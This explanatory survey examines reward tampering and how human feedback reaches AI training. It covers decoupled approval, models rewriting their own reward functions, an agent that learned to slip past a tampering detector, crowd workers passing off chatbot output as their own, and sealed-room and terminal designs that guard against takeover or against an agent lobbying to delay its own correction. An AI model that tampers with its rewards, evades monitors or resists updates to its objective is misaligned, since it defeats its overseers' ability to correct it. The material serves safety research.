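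Everitt and colleagues therefore consider calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that taped up the pictures knows there are no diamonds behind them, so it gets no reward for them. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and those beliefs include how the task is going.

| Change to the objective | Incentive it removes | What can still go wrong |
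|---|---|---|
| Use the current reward function and plan for later changes to it | Changing the function to get higher scores | The agent protects a faulty function from correction |
| Use the current reward function and plan as if it will never change | Influencing the function at all | The agent is unprepared for a new objective |
| Infer what the user wants from her feedback | Falsifying feedback | The designers' assumptions about feedback are wrong, or the agent pressures her for more |
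| Use the function she would have provided under a harmless policy | Influencing which function it gets | The agent ignores a real correction that she would not have made under that policy |
| Reward the agent's beliefs about the task | Faking observations, if the function reads beliefs correctly | The function misreads the beliefs |

The approach in the last row relies on the agent knowing what it has done. This helps against deliberate tampering but makes an honest mistake more harmful. If the keypad assistant took its own "approve" as evidence of what the user wanted, a reward function based on its beliefs would reward it for that false belief.

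These results also depend on how well the diagrams match the world. The protections for the reward function assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, an agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues left turning the principles into practical algorithms to future work.

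### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training procedure so that tampering doesn't reinforce itself. It uses approval feedback, in which the user judges how desirable an action is, including its long-term effects. Because this judgement already covers the future, the agent only tries to maximise approval at the current step, which is called myopic optimisation.

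At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its current policy, one to carry out and one, called the query, for the user to judge. The training program uses the user's score to make the query more or less likely in future. If the action the agent carries out tampers with the score to raise it, the query becomes more likely, whatever action it happens to be.

Suppose the keypad assistant can either write an email, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper with the log, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives. In ordinary training, where the user judges the action the assistant took, tampering scores 10 and writing the email scores 1, so the assistant learns to tamper. In decoupled training, if it chooses each option half the time, the scores are:

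| Action taken | Score when the query is the email | Score when the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Write the email | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Tampering has inflated both averages by 5, but the email's average is still higher by the true difference of 1, so the update favours the email.

The general proof takes one more line. Write k for the query, δ(s, k) for the user's true approval of it in situation s, and c for the amount that tampering adds. The update is proportional to

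(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where the last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. Averaged over all queries, that factor is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and can't all rise together. Since the agent samples the query independently of the action that determined c, the part of the update containing c also averages to zero. What remains is the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval.

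The method has a drawback for the keypad's user. If the assistant sends draft A and asks her about draft B, her press trains it but doesn't authorise either email. If she wants to approve each email before it goes out, she needs a separate press. Uesato and colleagues also describe a simpler arrangement, in which a person scores every proposed action before the agent takes it. That would prevent an action from corrupting its own score, but they consider it impractical because someone would have to be available at every step, whereas with decoupling people can answer later.

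### What decoupling assumes about tampering

The proof assumes that, in a given situation, corruption adds the same amount to the score for every possible query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate this assumption. It would hold if a user gradually became more generous with every score, but not if the assistant changed the user's tastes.

With a two-key pad, tampering can't raise every score equally, because it can change REJECT to APPROVE but can't raise APPROVE any higher. Suppose the assistant tampers in a fraction p of steps, and tampering turns every answer into APPROVE. The email still scores 1 on average and tampering scores p, so the email's lead shrinks from 1 to 1 − p. Training still favors the email, but less strongly as the assistant tampers more.

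A selective attack that approves queries about tampering and rejects queries about emails is worse. If the assistant tampers with probability p, the average score is p for tampering and 1 − p for the email. An assistant that starts out tampering less than half the time will learn to stop, while one that starts above half will learn to tamper more. If corruption could take any form, no method could learn from the feedback, because a tamperer could replace every score with the same number, leaving no information about what the user approved.

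The theory also assumes that the user understands the situation well enough to judge the long-term effects of an action. If she approves a plausible summary that leaves out something important, the assistant will learn to write more summaries like it, even with decoupling.

### Pushing blocks in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulator from Kumar and colleagues that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. Moving one block distorts the next reading, and moving the other distorts every later reading. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 points is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

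The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback they wrote and the feedback the agent read ever differed by more than 10. The approval came from a network rather than human judges. The network was trained on the task using rewards the blocks couldn't affect, and it was not designed to penalise tampering. The figures are averages over two training runs, with 5,000 episodes for each measurement.

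| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards the blocks couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

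Q-learning estimates how good each action is, and a policy gradient adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so that rate serves as a baseline. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched it.

Most of the drop in tampering came when the researchers switched from standard training to myopic approval, before they added decoupling. The approval agents collected apples as intended until their route took them near a block, which they then picked up or threw. They did not go looking for blocks, because a step that only creates a later chance to tamper earns no immediate reward. This protection depends on how much one action can do, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a single high-level action can start a long sequence of smaller ones. A keypad assistant that can run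 a script could rewrite the log in one step, so it would rely more on decoupling.

The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that was new to it. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to evade it by nudging each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether agents want reward. Moving the blocks raised the readings, and training reinforced whatever the agents had done, as Turner would predict for an agent that can reach the button early. The researchers measured where the blocks went but did not test whether the agents represented the source of their feedback.

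### Reward tampering in language models

Later work has moved from simulated rooms to language models. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so in less than 1% of trials in the held-out environments. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

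The 2026 review also cautions that the training sequence was artificial and might not arise in ordinary development. It discusses a 2025 study in which Bondarenko and colleagues found reasoning models gaming their tasks, and it reports reservations about how far that result extends beyond the test. Gaming a task leaves the reward process intact, so it is weaker evidence about tampering. The review's main uncertainty is whether models would do these things under natural conditions, since experiments have already shown that they can.

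Neither kind of experiment establishes whether a model is pursuing reward. A model that rewrites its reward function may be doing so to get reward, or it may be repeating a habit from earlier training, which rewarded it for exploiting whatever it could edit. Experimenters could look for the difference by letting the model edit a score that doesn't affect its reward. A model that was pursuing reward and understood the setup would have no reason to edit that score.

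Researchers have also continued to develop the myopic half of decoupled approval. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites MONA, a 2025 method that combines myopic optimisation with approval based on longer-term effects. It is intended to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as an assistant first getting access to the log and later writing an approval.

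## Can AI-written feedback enter training under a human label?

An AI's judgement can enter the log as human feedback without any tampering if a person passes it on. Suppose the keypad assistant drafts a long report that its user doesn't want to read. She pastes it into a chatbot, asks whether it is any good, and presses APPROVE when the chatbot says yes. The key, the cable and the logging software all work correctly, and the new row lists the source as "user". But the row doesn't record human feedback, because the chatbot made the judgement.

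If the chatbot runs on the same model as the assistant, the feedback is self-generated, and training teaches the model its own opinion as if it were the user's. If the chatbot comes from another company, the assistant learns that chatbot's opinion instead. Either way, the error is in the records, as it was when a script pressed APPROVE during a demonstration. This error is harder to trace because the script's developer can look up when it ran, whereas the user pressed the button herself at a believable time.

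A single user might admit that an AI wrote her feedback if the developers asked. But developers who need many thousands of judgements often buy them from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee. A worker who earns a fixed amount per task can make more per hour by having a chatbot do the tasks.

### Catching chatbots in crowd work

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar for each medical abstract they condensed into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers had to build their own detector to find out who had used a chatbot, because GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of the ten ChatGPT summaries they tried it on.

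The researchers trained a small language model to distinguish human-written text from ChatGPT's. The human-written text consisted of the original abstracts and 128 summaries that people had written for a 2019 study. For the rest, ChatGPT produced 320 summaries from the workers' instructions. The model correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back for testing, and 97% when the abstract was also new to it.

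The researchers then ran the detector on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It gave 21 of them (46%) more than a 50% chance of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) more than a 98% chance. The researchers separately checked these results against keystroke records. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human-written. Another 13 contained pasted text but shared little wording with the abstract, and the detector classified ten of those as machine-written at the 98% threshold.

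A larger study by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, followed a month later. They gave the same kind of task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and estimated that 33% to 35% had used a language model, depending on how they counted. The detector, which had no information about copying, flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the others.

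These rates are from the summer of 2023, and the researchers expected them to change as chatbots and habits changed, so they are weak evidence of how many workers use chatbots in 2026. The researchers also deliberately chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for chatbots. A worker rating two short emails can compare them in seconds, so a chatbot would save her very little time. Comparing two long technical answers is more like summarising a medical abstract, so the temptation to use a chatbot is probably closer to what it was in these studies.

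### A polite request and a blocked clipboard

Veselovsky and colleagues next tried to stop workers from using language models. They divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the task. Some workers were asked indirectly, through a request to summarise in their own words, some were asked directly not to use language models, and some read neither request. They also showed some workers the abstract as an image, to stop them copying the text, and disabled copy and paste for others. The table gives the detector's estimate of how many workers used a language model.

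| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate by about two-fifths, but it was still roughly one worker in six. The indirect request had no clear effect overall. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

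Asking workers afterwards was not a reliable way to find the rest. The researchers identified 31 workers using two other signs that rarely produce false positives: finishing impossibly fast and pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of these workers admitted using a language model. Where there was no obstacle, the direct request lowered the detector's estimate by less than four percentage points, but admissions fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, so some workers may have responded to the request by keeping quiet. With copy and paste disabled, however, more workers admitted use after a direct request than after none.

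Blocking the clipboard also removes evidence of AI use. Among workers who got the direct request and couldn't paste, the two clues identified no one, while the detector still estimated language model use at 15.8%. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that stricter measures can backfire when detection matters. They also noted that new tools could already read images, or call a language model on selected text without copying it.

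Checking the quality of the work may not help either. The summaries that the detector classified as machine-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it classified as human-written. A developer who paid bonuses for thorough summaries would have rewarded the workers who used chatbots.

### A rating leaves almost nothing to detect

These detection methods relied on a hundred words of text, but a rating may be a single key press, and APPROVE looks the same in the log whether a person or an AI chose it. Disabling copy and paste doesn't help, since a worker can read an AI's answer on her phone and press the key herself. Developers can still check timing, or whether some raters agree with each other suspiciously often, but careful raters also agree with each other.

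A modest share of borrowed judgements can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose 40% of people prefer draft A to draft B, while a popular chatbot recommends A 90% of the time. If 30% of raters pass on the chatbot's choice and the rest decide for themselves, the share of rows favouring A is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55.

A should score 0.41 below B under the rule that Christiano and colleagues used to turn choices into scores, but the reward model fitted to these rows scores A 0.20 above B. The order reverses once more than 20% of raters consult the chatbot, and collecting more rows from the same raters only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong order.

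### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Researchers can study how mislabelled AI feedback changes a model without deceiving anyone, because the training update is calculated the same way whoever made the judgement. Several groups have openly used a model's own judgement as its reward, and their experiments show how this changes the model's behaviour. The experiments don't show that any model believed a person was judging it, because nobody told the models this or tested who they thought the judge was.

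In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a language model maths problems without the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a program treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0. Suppose 20 solutions end in 7 and 12 end in 9. The average reward is 0.625, so training pushes the model towards each solution ending in 7 with a weight of 0.375 and away from each one ending in 9 with a weight of 0.625. If the right answer is 9, this pushes the model away from the right answer.

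On each of three sets of training problems, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate test problems at its peak. On two of the sets, the model matched the peak of a model trained with the true answers. On the third, a collection of about 17,000 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy maximizes the reward because solutions that always end in the same answer always agree.

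Similarly, in *No Free Lunch* (2025), rewards based on a model's confidence in a single answer improved reasoning early in training, but performance later fell below that of the untrained model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with four confidence rewards and found that they fail in different ways. A reward for the probability of the whole answer favours short answers, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average uncertainty favour repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, but even with the most stable settings the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

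### Why the loop amplifies what is already there

The same paper describes the process mathematically. Let p be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour. If training continued to the end with the vote held fixed, the odds on that answer would become

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β).

A real update goes only part of the way, but in the same direction. If each round doubles the odds of the answer 7, they rise from 20:12 to about 53:1, a probability of 98%, after five rounds. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so the model would have become equally sure of 7 if 7 were wrong.

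To see this on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

The result depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models, some with extra training in maths, with Llama models that were less prepared for such problems. The Qwen models could improve on new maths and science problems after training with rewards based on their own outputs. Across the study's tests, the Llama models tended to reach a high training reward quickly without improving much on new problems, and their reasoning often failed to support their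 answers.

The number of problems also affects whether training collapses. With majority voting, training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on a set of 30 problems. They suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer each time it attempts a given problem. Every solution then earns the average reward, so the reward stops changing the model. Under their explanation, a large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, and giving one answer to every problem becomes an easy way to earn the reward.

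### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how voting can produce early gains even if it only strengthens existing answers. All the problems in a batch adjust the same network, and at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those because the other problems outweighed the wrong votes.

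Random errors show why this is possible. Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of flipping to the other value. On average it becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Training subtracts the average reward, which removes the first ε and leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the labels flipped, the update is on average 40% as strong but points the same way. In experiments, Wilson and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels preserved the update's direction, and that the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as errors from a random reward.

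They then flipped the same share of labels, this time on the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. This ruined the direction of the update because the errors all pushed the model towards short answers. So the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they are wrong in the same way.

A tired rater who occasionally presses the wrong key makes errors that mostly cancel, but if ratings are copied from a chatbot that overrates long, polished emails, the same error appears in every row. In the Prolific study, the summaries classified as machine-written were more similar to one another than the human ones (46% compared with 27% on a measure of similarity). Nobody in these studies trained a model on the workers' text, so the effect on training is an inference, but it suggests that developers can't treat AI-written labels as ordinary noise.

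Wilson and colleagues' model trained on true answers still performed better in the end, and they don't claim that voting can replace true answers indefinitely. They expect voting to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions, or where repeated training on the same problems lets errors build up. The later collapse is consistent with this, since the model comes to give one answer to every question, an error that all the problems share.

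### Keeping the loop tied to something outside it

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the training data, was enough to choose when to stop. They also stabilised training by taking all the votes from the original model and keeping them fixed, so the model could not change its labels by changing its answers. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model also votes on a rephrased version of each question, and its votes stayed accurate where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply.

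*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that safeguards on voting still leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. Early stopping differs because it requires someone to know the right answers to a few problems.

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gets better results from self-judgement by giving it a minor role. Its agent does multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as finding and buying a product in an online shop. The agent writes a short strategy and then acts on it. Afterwards it rereads the whole attempt and flags any step that neither followed the strategy nor made progress. Each flag lowers that step's reward by 0.1. The rest of the reward comes mainly from the environment, which gives up to 1 for completing the task. The agent gets no reward for judging.

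The agent became a better judge as it trained. On 200 attempts, agreement between its flags and GPT-5.5's rose from 72.6% before training to 90.1% after 50 training steps. Some of that rise could have come from the agent making fewer mistakes, which left fewer difficult judgments. But the published figures also imply that it caught 89% of the bad steps, up from 74%, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the good ones, down from about 30%. Because GPT-5.5 is also a language model, the two may share errors, which would count as agreement.

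GPT-5.5 also checked for attempts in which the agent only appeared to follow its strategy. It flagged suspected cases in 1.5% of household tasks and 3% of shopping tasks, but confirmed none.

The effect of self-judgement depended on its weight. In tests with a smaller model, adding self-judgement at a weight of 0.1 raised success in the shop from 64.6% to 73.4%, while a weight of 1 lowered it to 61.8%. At a weight of 1, a single mistaken flag can reduce the reward for a step in a perfect attempt from 1 to 0, as if the attempt had failed. At 0.1, the flag reduces the reward only to 0.9, so the environment's verdict still mostly determines the reward.

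The keypad assistant's developers could copy this arrangement by letting its self-check routine subtract 0.1 from a draft's reward while the user's press stayed worth 1. This requires knowing which verdicts came from the routine and which came from the user. But if the user copied a verdict from a chatbot, the log would record it as hers and it would count in full.

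## Which physical channels for human judgement have been proposed, and what do they secure?

An ordinary keypad can't show whether a verdict is the user's own, but researchers have designed physical channels that control more of the path from person to machine. These include a guarded button, a sealed room, a terminal for revising an agent's objective and sensors that read brain activity. The first three mainly address the risk that a capable agent might seize or manipulate its reward, so they only partly help establish that a person made the judgement.

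### A button and its guards

A wire connects Byrnes's reward button to the agent's reward function, and the agent's owner offers to press it in return for work. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, for example, the owner might wait an extra year before pressing the button. In that year, lawyers and accountants can check how the agent made the money, and the police or the public may notice anything they missed. The owner can then make a considered judgement of the results before pressing, even if they couldn't follow what the agent was doing.

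Byrnes nevertheless calls the plan terrible, because the agent would do the work only while that was the easiest way to get the button pressed. A more capable agent might force or drug people into pressing it, or build a robot to press it. It would also have a reason to get rid of anyone who could disconnect the wire.

Security therefore has to cover much more than the button. It has to keep the agent away from its own code and reward channel, or the agent could build and connect a second button. It also has to stop the agent from copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power, and it has to protect the owner from manipulation and threats. Byrnes thinks such measures could delay a takeover but would fail against a superintelligence. He considers cryptographic tokens, perhaps issued by several people together, only slightly better than a button.

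The delay might still be useful. Byrnes discusses asking the agent for a better way to make AI safe and pressing the button if the answer is good. But the agent might give an answer that is convincing but wrong, and experts already disagree about what a good answer would look like. The owner could have one copy of the agent propose a plan and another argue against it, then reward whichever was more persuasive. Both copies would still want control of the buttons, though, so they might cooperate against the owner.

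Replacing the keypad with a reward button wired directly to the reward function would give software fewer chances to fake a press. But the design wouldn't check who pressed the button or whether that person had read the draft.

One commenter on Byrnes's analysis thought that a reward-seeking agent might be safer if it pursued only reward in the current training episode, because it would have less reason to seize the reward process. An earlier design combines a similar idea with a locked room.

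### A sealed room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent running on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only print text on a screen. The operator reads it, then enters a text reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode only.

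The room has one door, and opening it ends the episode. When the operator presses the door button, the software gives every remaining step a reward of 0 and an empty reply before the door opens. Suppose the operator goes in to judge 20 drafts and leaves after eight. The last 12 rewards are set to 0 before the door unlocks, so anything the agent has persuaded her to do outside comes too late to change any of the 20 rewards.

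Cohen and colleagues also sketch how to build the room, which they estimate a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. She types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the danger to her much smaller than that to a coal miner or an astronaut.

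The glass box needs at least one solid support, which could carry sound out of the room. The builders would have to damp the vibrations and mask what remained with random noise. They can limit how many bits the operator sends outside during an episode if information travels only as light, gravitational waves, waves in matter or packets of matter. The limit also depends on the operator being unable to start a nuclear reaction using only her body and clothes, or to control any particles with mass that she emits and that pass through glass.

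*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the same room and door rule.

### What the room's theorem guarantees

Even a perfect room does not resolve the ambiguity that the keypad assistant faces over whether its reward is the user's judgement or the byte in the log. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number stored in a memory cell, whatever the operator entered. It could then look for a way to trick her into doing something after she left the room that would alter the cell.

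Cohen and colleagues try to settle the matter through the agent's starting assumptions. The agent has a huge collection of world models, each of them a program, and plans each episode with the most probable one. Other things being equal, a model's starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the amount of working memory the program may use to predict rewards during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Between episodes a program can use as much memory as it likes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can therefore manage with a small ℓ. A model that tracks outside events during the episode needs a larger one. If it needs 20 extra cells and β is 0.5, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. If β is 0.1, it starts with a hundred-billion-billionth.

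The paper calls a world model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. An agent that plans with such a model sees nothing to gain from changing the outside world. The theorem is that

P(from some episode onwards, every model the agent plans with is benign) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof assumes that the collection contains a true model of the world, that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during the episode than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes, so the room does not make the agent useless.

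The memory assumption is the most debatable. Predicting a room plausibly takes less memory than predicting the room and the world around it, but Cohen and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence. Among above-average programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also puts no limit on how many episodes pass before the agent settles on benign models. Nobody could run the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

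A benign model can also be wrong about the person. In one benign model, reward depends on whether a laser beam inside the room is blocked, no matter who or what blocks it. The agent doesn't need to represent the operator's judgement. Cohen and colleagues write, "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure", and for simple tasks they would let an automatic program give the rewards.

The agent can still influence the operator while she is in the room. It benefits from giving a convincing answer, and a correct answer benefits it more only if she can recognise that it is correct. Because the agent loses its remaining rewards if she opens the door early, it may also have a reason to persuade her to stay until the episode's time limit. Cohen and colleagues treat deception inside the room as a fault that people can survive and fix. If a solution turns out to be bad, a better-informed team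 can enter the room next time and ask for the best argument against the agent's new proposal.

This arrangement suits an agent that gives advice better than one that acts on the user's behalf. The keypad assistant could draft the hotel cancellation in the room, but it couldn't send the email before the door opened, and by then the user could take the draft out and send it herself.

### A terminal for changing the objective

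Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives people a terminal for revising the agent's goals instead of scoring each piece of work. The agent has a fixed outer reward function, the container, which looks up an inner one, the payload. Authorised people can replace the payload from the terminal. The terminal could accept computer code or plain instructions, such as an order never again to take a shortcut by driving over the cat.

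An agent that maximised whatever payload was installed would have a reason to interfere with the people at the terminal. It might delay an update that lowered its score, or talk them into uploading a payload that always returned a huge number. Holtman's container removes much of this incentive by compensating the agent for each change:

reward = i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i.

Here i is the current payload and p is the one from a moment earlier. The payload scores the change in the world from x to x′. V_p and V_i are the total scores the agent could expect from then on if it kept p or i forever. When nobody has changed the payload, p and i are the same and the last two terms cancel.

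Holtman tests the idea in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps and builds ten cars a step. At first the payload gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After six steps, people decide they want electric cars and upload a payload that takes away 2 points for each petrol car. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the old payload would have given 380 points over the remaining 19 steps, and the new one gives 190. The balancing terms add the 190-point difference.

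The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the rest of its resources to lobby for a delay to the update. An agent without the balancing terms lobbies, and with enough lobbying power it prevents the update. An agent with the terms never lobbies in this simulation, because it would build one fewer car and gain nothing.

### Where the balancing terms fall short

Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current payload will last forever, and that it is indifferent to "who or what controls" the future signals from the terminal. The first property requires the terminal to report the previous payload correctly. The second also requires that the signals inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

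An agent that acts as if nothing will change can prepare badly for an update. In one version of the factory, just before the update, the agent stops work to build extra machinery for petrol cars, which it never uses. In another, it skips maintenance on the electric-car machinery because the current payload favours petrol cars, and the machinery breaks a few steps after the update. Holtman compares this with a government office that keeps paying out a subsidy until the day the policy changes, even if everyone there knows the subsidy has failed. Ignoring future changes leaves decisions to the people in charge, but they may have to add penalties to the payload to get the agent to maintain the machinery sensibly.

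The balancing terms don't always stop the lobbying either. In a second simulation, people who find that an update has had no effect will eventually attack the factory and disable its petrol-car machinery. The agent calculates the compensation from a hypothetical future in which it ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. That future now includes the attack, so the compensation is too small and the agent again has an incentive to delay the update. It lobbied at the five settings tested from 0.4 to 0.8 on the simulation's scale of lobbying power, but not at the lower or higher settings. Holtman was unsure whether any design could remove the remaining incentive in every real case.

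The proof also covers only the digital signals inside the agent's computer. The agent might still take the terminal apart for spare parts. Holtman's physical design therefore puts the computer in its own building, away from the factory, and the terminal further away still. Long cables, mostly underground, connect them. Sensors monitor a five-metre zone around the computer, and any object that enters it sets off an alarm and lowers the agent's reward.

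The penalty has to be the right size. Holtman caps the reward for building cars at about twice the expected rate, then makes the penalty large enough to cancel anything the agent could gain from a break-in. An arbitrarily large penalty would be worse, because the agent might neglect the factory to put all its resources into defending the computer, perhaps endangering bystanders. The penalty also deters a break-in only if the agent expects the break-in to trigger it. In one thought experiment, the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot, wrongly predicts that the sensors will almost certainly miss it, and sends it to tamper with the computer.

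Cables need protection too, because the agent could dig up the one that reports how many cars the factory has built and feed in false figures. Encryption would stop that, but the agent could still attack the sensor at one end or the computer at the other, or stage fake scenes in front of the sensor.

The second property creates the most important limit for the keypad's user. An agent that doesn't care who or what controls the terminal has little reason to forge an update, but also little reason to stop anyone else from forging one. If the user's colleague or a stray script used the terminal to tell the assistant to send every draft without asking, the assistant would obey. The design relies on a lock or a password to keep unauthorised people out, and its proof does not cover either.

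### Reading a judgement from the brain

A signal from the body seems more directly tied to the person than a key or a terminal. When people notice an error, their brains produce an involuntary electrical response called an error-related potential. Electrodes on the scalp can record it as a small dip about 80 milliseconds after a person's own mistake, followed by a larger rise. A program called a decoder then estimates from the recording whether the person saw an error.

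Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this estimate into a reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past obstacles. If the decoder gave a 70% probability that the person had seen an error, the brain-derived part of the reward was 0.3. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It succeeded in none with only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, and in 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward.

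The benefit depends on how much weight the brain signal gets. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot arm succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals. The rate rose to 37% at the best of the five weights tested but fell to 14% at the heaviest. These differences are only weak evidence, because results varied around the averages by 32 to 45 percentage points.

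Decoder accuracy also varies between studies and between people. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 articles and found average accuracies between 54% and 87.2%, all measured in laboratories. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* reports about 90% with both simulated and real robots, although individual results ranged from 73% to 99%.

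Even a good decoder produces many false alarms when errors are uncommon. Suppose 20 of the keypad assistant's next 100 drafts are bad and 80 are good, and a decoder correctly classifies 80% of her reactions to each kind. It will flag 16 bad drafts and 16 good ones, so half its alarms will be false. Training could average out random mistakes, as it did with randomly flipped labels, but Achanccaray and colleagues report that boredom and heavy mental work both weaken the response. The decoder would therefore tend to miss bad drafts when she was tired of reading them, and the assistant would learn that long, tedious drafts rarely contain errors.

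### What a brain response leaves open

An error response doesn't reliably reveal what the person thought had gone wrong. In *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors*, Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng (2022) had people and a program take turns moving an object along a path on a screen. Sometimes the object moved in a different direction from the key the person had pressed, and sometimes the program made a wrong move on its own turn. A classifier distinguished errors from correct moves with about 80% accuracy, but distinguished the two kinds of error with only about 73% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

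People also respond to their own mistakes. If the user noticed a typo in her request while reading a good draft, the assistant might get a low reward for her typo. Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues cite evidence that people may not react this way to unexpected events that don't affect the outcome of a task, so some errors may produce no response. Other responses may come too late to be detected, because decoders analyse a short window after a particular event, such as a robot's movement, and a reader may take a minute to realise that an email cancels the wrong booking.

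A brain signal also doesn't prove that a person was present. While the simulated arm trained, Kim and colleagues played the decoder recordings from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot make mistakes. This was a reasonable way to test the method, but it shows that stored brain responses can train a machine that the people recorded never saw. Software had to match the recordings to the arm's movements, so the signals came from people but weren't their judgements of the arm.

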